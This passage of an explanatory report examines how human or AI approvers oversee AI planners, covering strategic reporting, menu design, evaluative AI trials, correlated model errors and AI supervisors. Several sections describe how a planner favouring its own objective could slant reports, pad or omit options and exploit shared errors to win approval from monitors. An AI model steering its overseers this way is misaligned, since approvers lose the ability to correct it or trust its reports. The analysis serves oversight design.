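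Even this estimate is uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to state a view. Writing down reasons and giving them to a colleague might make people less willing to switch, but this could also keep them attached to a poor first idea when the planner's option is better. The clearer benefit is that a record of their first view shows when approvers change their minds. An organisation could count how often they switch towards the planner's option and ask what new fact convinced them.

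Turner suggests instructing an AI assistant to state its choices of method and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This would at least correct the one-sidedness of the agents in the experiment. Neither Turner nor the experiment offers evidence of how well it works, and the planner would still write both sides of the argument.

Running the analysis both ways may be more informative. Four decisions with two options each produce 16 possible analyses, and an agent can run all of them with little effort. If 15 support extending the programme, the agent's preferences about method hardly matter. If eight do, the recommendation depends on those choices, and the approver knows that she needs to make them herself. This works only if the list of decisions includes the ones that matter, and a planner that draws up the list can still leave one out.

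A separate evaluator adds little if it reads only the planner's report, because it has the same evidence as the approver. Suppose instead that it investigates each plan itself, passes every good plan and catches some of the bad ones. In the review of 100 plans, the approver's gain depends on whether the planner responds by changing its reporting rule.

| Bad plans the evaluator would catch | Approver's result per plan if the planner keeps its rule | Her result if the planner adapts |
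|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An evaluator that catches half of the bad plans would at first stop 15 of the 30 that now get approval. But the planner can then issue favourable reports for 60 bad plans instead of 30. The evaluator stops 30 of those, the other 30 pass, and the approver again gains nothing. The approver keeps some of the benefit only if the evaluator catches more than four in seven bad plans. The planner need not intend this, since training that rewards approval could push its reports the same way. An AI evaluator that shares the planner's errors may also catch fewer bad plans than its test scores suggest.

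Conclusively testing a random half of the plans would help the approver more than having an evaluator examine every plan and catch half of the bad ones. She would know which plans had been tested, so she could accept the good tested plans and refuse the bad ones. For the untested plans, she would still rely on the planner's reports, which the planner could not make more lenient without losing her approval. She would gain 0.15 per plan even if the planner knew about the tests and adapted to them.

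Testing all the plans with favourable reports would give her the full 0.3 per plan, before subtracting the cost of the tests. Each of those tests is worth 0.5 to her, because half the time it saves her from a loss of 1. For a bypass, the city might commission its own traffic count or choose the years the forecast must cover. Somebody other than the planner needs to choose the test, because even a perfectly honest laboratory can be part of the planner's strategy if the planner decides what it measures.

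## One recommendation or several options

An approver who is wary of a single plan might ask for several, but this helps her only if one of them is closer to her ideal than the plan she would have received anyway. In the road budget, her ideal is 30 per cent for new roads, a refusal leaves the share at 10, and the planner favours 60. A planner with this information can offer her 50, 55 and 58. She picks 50, which it would have submitted as a single plan. The planner has no reason to include a share closer to 30, because it can get 50 approved without one.

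A planner that is unsure what the approver will accept may have a reason to offer her several options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies a proposer who does not know the approver's ideal outcome and may offer her any menu, from which she picks one option or none. It finds that the proposer often does better with a menu than with the best single offer, and that the approver can gain too.

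### Why a planner might offer a real choice

Suppose the planner thinks the approver's ideal is equally likely to be 20 or 40. The approver accepts at most 30 if her ideal is 20, but accepts even 60 if it is 40.

| What the planner submits | Result if her ideal is 20 | Result if her ideal is 40 | Average share for new roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 10, because she refuses | 60 | 35 |
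| A menu of 20 and 60 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

With a single plan, the planner would submit 60 and risk a refusal. Adding 20 to the menu raises the planner's average result from 35 to 40, because an approver who wants 20 now gets it instead of refusing. An approver who wants 40 is equally far from both options, and by assumption she takes the one the planner prefers, 60, so the menu doesn't change her outcome.

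The menu can also make an approver worse off. If the planner estimates a 70 per cent chance that her ideal is 20, its best single plan is 30, which both kinds of approver accept. The menu of 20 and 60 gives the planner a slightly higher average, 32. But an approver whose ideal is 40 ends up 20 points from it with the menu, compared with 10 with the single plan.

When the approver's ideal could lie anywhere in a range, the best menu depends on which ideals the planner considers most likely. Suppose the planner starts with a menu of every share from 10 to 60 and removes those between 30 and 50. An approver whose ideal lies between 30 and 40 then chooses 30, and one whose ideal lies between 40 and 50 chooses 50. The planner loses by creating this gap if lower ideals are more common, because more approvers move down than up, but it may gain if higher ideals are more common.

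In Kartik and colleagues' model, the proposer should offer everything between the fallback and its own ideal if it is sufficiently risk-averse, or if higher ideals for the approver within that range are never more likely than lower ones. It should offer only its own ideal if higher ideals for the approver are at least as likely as lower ones and the proposer's loss grows in proportion to the distance from its ideal.

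A cautious planner, whose loss grows with the square of the distance, has more to gain from a wide menu. Suppose it considers every ideal from 10 to 60 equally likely for the approver. Its best single plan is about 43, which she refuses one time in three, and the average share is about 32. If it lets her choose any share from 10 to 60, she gets her ideal every time and the average rises to 35. The planner prefers this arrangement, even though it gives up most of its proposal power to an approver who still cannot draft anything.

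In many intermediate cases, the best menu runs from some minimum share up to the proposer's favourite. Kartik and colleagues prove this for bell curves and some other distributions of approvers' ideals, if the proposer's loss is linear, quadratic or a mixture of the two. Unless the best menu contains only the proposer's favourite, its minimum is usually lower than the best single offer. When it is lower, no approver is worse off with the menu than with the single offer, and some are better off.

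An AI planner could learn to offer such menus without reasoning about vetoes if its training used the planner's own objective to score whichever plan the approver picked. But many systems presumably return three options because a designer told them to, and in that case the theory gives no reason to expect the two extra options to be useful.

### Agreeable approvers get fewer options

An approver can get more choice when the proposer expects more disagreement. Kartik and colleagues show that, among menus with a minimum, the minimum falls when the proposer comes to think the approver's ideal is likely to be lower, provided this shift holds across the whole range of ideals. The usual theory of delegation predicts the opposite, because a boss gives more freedom to a subordinate who shares her aims and knows more than she does. Here the proposer offers choice only to avoid a refusal, so it offers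 less to an approver who seems likely to say yes.

The result applies, for example, to a salesperson who earns more commission on better products and decides which ones to show. Wealthier customers see fewer products if they tend to value quality more. Similarly, an AI system might stop showing modest plans to an approver who has a record of accepting ambitious ones.

The menu also shrinks as the planner learns more about the approver's preferences. In one of Kartik and colleagues' numerical examples, translated to the road budget, the planner's best guess of her ideal share is 32.5. As the planner becomes more certain of this, the lowest share on its menu approaches 55. She can still choose any share between 55 and 60, but none of these is better for her than refusing.

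This gives the approver a reason to keep her preferences to herself. If she tells a planner with different aims that she wants 30, it will offer her 50. Kartik and colleagues also consider customers who can prove facts about their tastes before the salesperson chooses what to show. If he would show the whole range to a customer he knew nothing about, no customer gains by revealing anything. But if the planner shares the approver's aims, telling it what she wants is the obvious way to get a good plan. Her best policy therefore depends on whether the planner shares her aims, which she may be unable to check.

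The theory also assumes that the planner will not offer another menu after a refusal. Kartik and colleagues expect this assumption to matter little when the best menu already contains every option between the fallback and the proposer's favourite. In other cases, the approver could face the repeated bargaining described earlier, where a refusal may reveal too much.

### Shortlists that leave out the unlikely answers

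In most experiments on AI menus, the system and the person have the same goal, usually a correct answer. Many use prediction sets, in which the system gives several possible answers instead of its single best guess. A method called conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to build sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent.

The largest recent experiment extends the idea to a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), people played a game in which they fought a wildfire by choosing which burning tile of a map to tackle next. An AI agent scored the possible moves, and players could choose only from its top move and those that scored nearly as well. The researchers adjusted this cutoff by observing how well people played with different settings.

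In the study, 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. Players with the shortlist did about 30 per cent better than players without it and over 2 per cent better than the AI agent on its own. Most of the 30 per cent improvement came from the AI, since the agent was already far better than unaided players. The 2 per cent improvement may be more relevant to approvers, because an agent playing alone behaves like one whose first recommendation always gets approved. Straitouri and colleagues did not compare the shortlist with a single recommendation that players could override.

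Their players could not choose a move outside the shortlist. An earlier experiment suggests why this may help. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. Unaided, people were right 76 per cent of the time, and the AI classifier 85 per cent. At every competitive setting of the system, people gave more correct answers when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could also select "Other" and give an answer outside it.

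*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains this result. When people could choose an answer outside the set, they corrected fewer cases where the set lacked the right answer than they got wrong where the set contained it. The arithmetic makes this likely. If 95 sets in 100 contain the right answer, "Other" can help in at most five cases. Even if people get all five right, they do worse overall if they also choose "Other" in six cases where they would have picked the right answer from the set.

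Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez found that people did better with smaller sets of options unless the images were very easy. But a smaller set is also more likely to omit the right answer, so the best size is small enough to make the choice easier and large enough that the right answer is likely to be included.

A set whose size varies can also show how sure the system is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial that compared conformal sets, which grow when the system is less certain, with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. A planner that always returns three plans gives the approver no such signal, because it may have found three good plans, or found one and padded the list.

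It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from the set itself. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory does not settle the best way for a person to use a prediction set, and that nobody has a clear account of how sets compare with other ways of showing uncertainty, such as a probability for each answer.

Conformal prediction also needs past cases with known right answers. These exist for photographs of dogs and lorries but not for shares of a road budget, so there is no way to guarantee that a planner's options will include the right plan 95 per cent of the time.

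### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems present the most plausible options, with evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. He called this approach evaluative AI. The person decides which options to examine and when. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely conditions, leaves several possibilities, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and gives the evidence for and against each. The doctor makes the diagnosis, but the system still draws up the shortlist.

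Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested a version of this with 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no AI help, one received a yes-or-no recommendation, and two received a recommendation with either an explanation or a tool for exploring alternative interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Everyone did 10 practice rounds with feedback and 10 without.

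People who used evaluative AI, which let them explore evidence without a recommendation, took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so on these measures alone, evaluative AI slowed people down without a clear gain in accuracy.

The groups differed in the kinds of mistakes they made. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell "yes" cases from "no" cases from their threshold, the amount of evidence they require before saying yes. Compared with people working without AI, the threshold was 0.19 units lower for people who received a bare recommendation, 0.21 lower for those who could also explore alternatives, and 0.34 lower for those whose recommendation came with an explanation. For people who had AI help but no recommendation,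 the threshold was not significantly different from that of people working alone.

The shift is measured in standard deviations of the noise in a person's judgment, so it can be applied to the earlier approver, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. She accepted a plan that was 1 unit worse than refusal 16 per cent of the time. If a recommendation lowered her threshold by 0.19 to 0.34 units, she would accept that plan 21 to 25 per cent of the time. She would also reject fewer good plans, so her overall accuracy could stay the same.

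A lower threshold isn't always worse. Benk and Miller's participants were strongly inclined to say no when they worked alone, so a push towards yes may have corrected some excess caution. An approver has to consider whether a wrong yes or a wrong no would be worse for her. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had similar thresholds. But their participants were members of the public recruited online, so this is weak evidence about professional engineers or budget analysts.

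Two experiments from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about accuracy. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. All participants saw some of the AI's evidence, but only one group saw its recommendation.

| | Recommendation, with its evidence | Evidence for the AI's choice, with the choice hidden | Evidence on all three prices, no recommendation |
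|---|---|---|---|
| Error in stated probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the recommendation seems to account for nearly all of the fall in mistaken agreement, since mistaken agreement was about equally low in both groups that didn't see one. Evidence on all the options instead helped people use the AI when it was right, which they often failed to do when they saw evidence for an unnamed answer.

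Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. This favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the AI. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate AI, the recommendation would lead to fewer mistakes of these two kinds in total once the AI was right more than about 76 per cent of the time.

The AI in the other experiment was close to that point. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The four were drawn from 20 cases, of which the AI got 15 right. People who could open evidence for and against had a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), compared with 0.17 for those who saw only a recommendation and 0.20 for those without AI. These differences were not statistically significant,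 but they give no hint that the evidence helped. People who could open the evidence also took longer, about 52 seconds per decision compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation.

Only 63 per cent of the people in Kornowicz's evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. When the group's members later described their reasoning, they mentioned an average of 1.6 characteristics of the individuals they had judged, while people without AI mentioned 3.1. Removing the recommendation did not make them reason as they would have without AI. However, each person made only four judgments, and a yes-or-no question about income leaves little room for exploring several options.

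Together, these experiments give no good reason to expect that approvers will generally be more accurate if they see evidence instead of a recommendation. They suggest that a recommendation makes people more willing to approve, which matters if the planner aims to get approval.

### Steering through the menu

A planner can affect the approver's choice by leaving options out. Suppose the planner thinks the approver is probably either very cautious or nearly in agreement with it. Kartik and colleagues show that its best menu may then include some low options and its favourite, with nothing in between. If the menu is 10 to 25, plus 60, an approver whose ideal is 45 picks 60, though she would have picked 45 if it had been offered.

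Kartik and colleagues cite a similar problem in *Beck v. Alabama*, a 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court considered juries that could only convict a defendant of a capital crime or acquit. The Court reasoned that if the evidence showed a serious violent offence but left doubt about the capital charge, withholding a lesser charge would increase the risk of an unwarranted conviction. This is the judgment of experienced lawyers rather than an experimental finding, but it matches the model's prediction for an approver who is not offered a middle option.

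Marking one option as recommended may reduce the benefit of showing others. In Benk and Miller's study, participants who could explore alternatives to a recommendation lowered their thresholds about as much as those who got only the recommendation. An approver who wants to compare three plans on their merits might therefore ask the planner not to recommend one.

The human approver also depends on the evidence attached to each option. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, the AI's evidence strongly favoured a medium price for a house in the high band, and every participant who saw evidence on all three prices chose medium. The AI had simply made a mistake, but a planner could produce the same result by investigating the plan it ranks highest more thoroughly than the others.

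The order of the options and the choice of default could also influence what people approve. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to list the most likely option first and sometimes to preselect it, so that people can proceed without reading the rest. This is convenient when the system is guessing what the user wants, but when the planner has its own objective, the same layout would let people approve the option that best serves that objective with a single click. The paper also recommends offering diverse options, limiting their number, and making the differences between similar ones clear. These precautions are sensible, but they are design advice, not experimental results.

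There is less evidence on weak options and near-duplicates. An approver who judges every plan correctly will ignore the plans at 55 and 58 when the plan at 50 is available. A less careful approver might see 50 as the moderate choice because the other two are worse. The experiments by Straitouri, Cresswell, Le, Kornowicz, Benk and their colleagues did not plant such options, so they cannot show how often people would be misled by them.

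### Who writes the menu, how long it is and whether she can leave it

In all of these experiments, the system that chose the options was designed to help people get the right answer, which probably matters more than any detail of the display. Restricting people to the offered options helped them sort images because the classifier had no incentive to exclude the right category. A planner that favours 60 has an incentive to exclude 30, so preventing the approver in the road budget from choosing outside the offered options would remove their only protection.

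Offering more options also gives her more chances to accept a bad plan by mistake, as repeated submissions did. If every plan is 1 unit worse than refusal and she misjudges each independently, offering five plans instead of one raises her chance of accepting one from 16 to 58 per cent. Near-duplicates would add less risk because she would tend to misjudge them alike, but they would also add less choice. More options are worth having only if some are likely to be good.

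People sorting images could choose "Other" and give their own answer, but an approver who chooses "None of these" gets the fallback. If the fallback is bad enough, she will take the least bad plan on the menu, and the planner can write the menu with that in mind. In the road budget, a better fallback would help her more than any number of extra plans between 50 and 60.

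## When drafts and approvers come from related models

The city could ask five AI systems to draft the road budget and let the approver pick the best draft. This gives her a real choice only if the drafts differ. If all five systems learned from much the same text and work from the same prompt, they may all make the same mistake, leaving her no draft without it. Drafts are correlated when their errors tend to coincide.

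Models from rival companies can have a lot in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems write and test, warns that vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and evaluate against the same tests. It adds that however many models check a program, they all judge it against a specification none of them wrote. A shared prompt has the same effect on drafting. If the city writes in its prompt that traffic will grow by 4 per cent a year, all five drafts will probably assume it.

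### What the best of five is worth

Suppose the quality of drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If five drafts are independent, the best of them is on average 1.16σ better than a typical draft. Now suppose that the quality of any two drafts has correlation ρ. A common way to model this, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies to language models' errors, is to combine a factor that all the drafts share with one that is specific to each:

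quality = average + σ(√ρ × *C* + √(1 − ρ) × *I*)

*C* is the same for all five drafts and *I* is different for each, so the best draft is the one with the highest *I*. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average gain from choosing is therefore √(1 − ρ) times the gain with independent drafts. At a correlation of 0.6, this factor is √0.4, or 0.63, and the best of five beats the average by 0.74σ instead of 1.16σ.

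| Correlation between drafts | Gain from the best of 5 | Gain from the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16σ | 1.87σ |
| 0.3 | 0.97σ | 1.56σ |
| 0.6 | 0.74σ | 1.18σ |
| 0.9 | 0.37σ | 0.59σ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the approver would need 19 drafts to gain as much as she would from five independent ones. Choosing among five correlated drafts also cannot remove a flaw they all share. About one time in ten, the shared factor lowers every draft by at least 1σ. When it lowers them by exactly 1σ, the best of the five is still 0.26σ worse, on average, than an ordinary draft.

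These figures assume that she can tell which draft is best. Suppose instead that her judgment of each draft has an independent error, also with standard deviation σ. The draft that looks best to her then beats the average by 0.82σ if the drafts are independent, but by only 0.39σ if their correlation is 0.6. Correlation now reduces the gain by more than half, because the drafts differ less from one another while her errors stay the same size.

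Similarity helps her in one way, by leaving a planner with bad aims less to select from. In the earlier example, her errors about the plans were independent, and she accepted the best-looking of 20 bad plans 97 per cent of the time. If her errors had a correlation of 0.6, she would accept it about 58 per cent of the time.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 13 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

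Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, often because it was attractive. But a shared mistake harms a vote just as much when it comes from a tempting option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

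Using more capable models does not seem to solve the problem. In the leaderboard data, more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

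Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). For these three models it is 1.4. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. If the approver averages five AI estimates of a bypass's cost, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, she gets about as much information as she would from 1.5 independent estimates.

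The correlation between pairs of models can still understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a bell-curve model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure rests on few problems, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 8 per cent. Whatever the exact rate, nobody choosing among the 67 answers can be right when all of them are wrong. The σ calculation above uses the same kind of bell curve, so it may make five drafts look safer than they are.

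Plans rely heavily on estimates and forecasts, and models share errors there too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when a few extreme cases carried less weight. Repeated attempts by the same model varied almost independently around that model's average, so asking it again produces different numbers clustered around the same wrong value.

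*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the human figures come from earlier research and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Some pairs of models may be much more independent than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between the deviations of eight models across 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between those of Claude and Gemini. With 62 tasks, the true figure for that pair could plausibly be as high as 0.36, which would still be low. A buyer therefore needs to measure the correlation between the models it plans to combine, on tasks like its own.

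### Similar wording and similar plans

An approver who wants a choice needs drafts that lead to different outcomes. Two road budgets can share most of their sentences but differ in how much they spend on new roads, or be worded quite differently and both put 50 per cent into new roads. The best-known study of sameness in AI writing does not measure differences in outcome.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. Another model converted each response into a list of numbers, which the researchers compared to score similarity, with 1 for identical responses. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.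 Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto, word for word.

For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported that responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison shows little, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In their own comparison, pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. In the original data, responses to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

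Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each response compared time to. Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent included a river. They found this high concentration of ideas without using similarity scores. But nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The evidence supports a worry that models return the same few ideas, but it doesn't show that they do so more than people would.

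None of these requests was for a plan. The city could test this itself by requesting 50 draft budgets from each model and recording what share of each budget goes to new roads and which sites and contractors it lists. If 45 of a model's 50 drafts include the same bypass, differences in wording hardly matter.

### AI systems as approvers

An AI approver can check every step of a long task at little cost, but it may share the planner's mistakes and so approve them. The example below uses approximate accuracies and correlations from Hossain and colleagues. Suppose a planner chooses between two routes, and an AI approver accepts the choice if it would have made the same one. The planner is wrong 8 per cent of the time.

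| Approver | Wrong overall | Correlation with the planner's errors | Planner's mistakes it accepts | Planner's good choices it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As capable as the planner, with independent errors | 8% | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| As capable as the planner, from another leading developer | 8% | 0.56 | 60% | 4% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 45% | 33% |

The approver from another leading developer is right 92 per cent of the time on cases unrelated to the planner's mistakes, but it accepts 60 per cent of the mistakes this planner makes. Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, but for the same reason, we cannot infer from this how many of a related planner's own mistakes it would catch. The small open-weight model, which anyone can download, catches more of the planner's mistakes but also rejects a third of the good choices.

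*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect, in which AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether written answers from 39 models were correct. The study measured similarity by how often a judge and a model gave the same answer to multiple-choice versions of the questions, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

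A large Qwen model, acting as judge, marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice test, 51 per cent to 41. Most judges and models in the study date from 2024, but Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

Shared mistakes alone can produce the same pattern, even if judges don't prefer familiar writing. In the second part of their study, Kim and colleagues used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking the others, so no judge read any text or explanation. Each key still overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because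 it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever the key itself was wrong.

Other biases come from how answers are presented. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight models that return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. These models are attractive as approvers because they cost about one thirty-seventh as much as ordinary AI judges. All eight sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, which the ordinary judges released in 2026 hardly ever did. When researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent. Such an approver might therefore give a plan a different verdict if it were written emotionally rather than plainly.

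### Supervisors before irreversible steps

Approving a sequence of actions is harder than marking an answer, because the supervisor does not know whether the work will succeed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where small AI agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible step, such as sending a refund, a second AI system saw the work so far and the next action. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another.

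The researchers used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. After an intervention, they restored the system to its exact earlier state and let the agent continue five times from the replacement action and five times from its original one. A supervisor's score is the agent's success rate after the replacement action minus its success rate after the original one, so the supervisor gets no credit for problems the agent would have fixed unaided.

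| Supervisor | Rise in success on failing runs, in percentage points | Interventions in runs that would have succeeded | Average length of output per check, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 1,008 |

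All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they were good at recognising that a run needed help. They were less good at choosing a correction that would save it. Under approval-only oversight, they could not have replaced the action at all. Refusing a wrong refund, for example, would have stopped it but left the customer waiting for the right one.

When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a whole failed run and knew that it had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, 14.5 more than when it supervised the same runs live. As a live supervisor, it often intervened early to make the agent read a document or look up an order, and the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear gap between them. Choosing an approver by how well it explains past failures could therefore be a mistake, though the evidence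 comes from only one model.

A model can apparently catch mistakes in review that it made while working, perhaps because it spends more effort on each check. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, and as a supervisor it intervened in all 62 and came close to the top score. It must have rescued some of its own runs, because rescuing all 21 others would not have been enough to reach that score. Canale and Soulis do not report separate results for each supervisor on its own runs and on other models' runs.

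This was one simulated shop with small agents making unintentional mistakes. The confidence intervals are about 10 points either way, and the gap between the top two supervisors is much smaller than that.

### Making drafts and approvals more independent

Buying from different developers is the easiest remedy, but several studies suggest that it helps only a little. In the leaderboard data, after adjustment for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found average error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same provider and leading models from different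 ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which combining models reduced shared failures by less than half as much as it would have if the models' failures were independent.

Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation much more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 without the other models. On a second set of cases, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0. More independence helps only if the extra approvers are accurate enough.

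There is little evidence that similar fine-tuning causes models to share errors, or that using models trained in other ways would help. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on preference judgments, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Asking for variety changes the drafts, but perhaps not the ideas in them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five reworded prompts, such as one asking for something original that avoided clichés, on 15 models and 12 topics. Every rewording increased the measured diversity of the text. With the most effective rewordings, the share of responses built on the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, counting only responses that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The researchers did not test whether the more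 varied responses were any good, which would matter to an approver choosing a road plan.

Giving each drafter different information makes sense in principle, but the studies of shared error did not test it directly, since they gave every model the same questions. One system could receive the traffic counts and another the maintenance records, with neither seeing the city's growth forecast. This would remove errors that come from the shared prompt, but not those that come from shared training. Each draft would also rest on less information, so average quality might fall.

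Another untested remedy is to withhold the planner's arguments from the approver. The results on tone suggest that removing the planner's prose would help, particularly with cheap approvers. But the leaderboard judges read no arguments either, and they still accepted the mistakes they shared. The approver would also miss any correct argument it would not have thought of itself.

Drafts written by people may be the most promising addition, though the case for them rests on assumptions. Suppose the quality of a human draft has a correlation of 0.2 with that of an AI draft, while two AI drafts have a correlation of 0.6. If the approver has one AI draft, adding a human draft that is equally good on average raises the expected quality of the better draft by 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a second AI draft. The human draft could be a third of a standard deviation worse on average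 and still help as much as the second AI draft. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess based on how human forecasters differ from one another, and drafts that people write with an AI assistant would probably have a correlation closer to 0.6.

An organisation can test any combination of planner and approver on the same past cases with known outcomes and count how often both are wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this purpose. If the planner fails on 30 of 400 past cases and the approver accepts 18 of those failures, the approver misses 60 per cent of this planner's mistakes, whatever its score on a public benchmark. With only 30 failures, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent. The estimate also covers only mistakes that somebody has since discovered.

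## Requiring alternatives: what environmental review shows

An approver who asks for several plans may still receive small variations on one. Since 1970, the United States has tried to stop federal agencies from offering the public that kind of choice. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency that wants to build, fund or permit a project with significant effects on the environment must first write an environmental impact statement that discusses other ways of meeting the same need. Kanatas and Smith note that courts have called this discussion the "heart" and the "linchpin" of the document. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, reported that more than half the world's nations required some form of assessment, but that it had much less influence than its early supporters had hoped.

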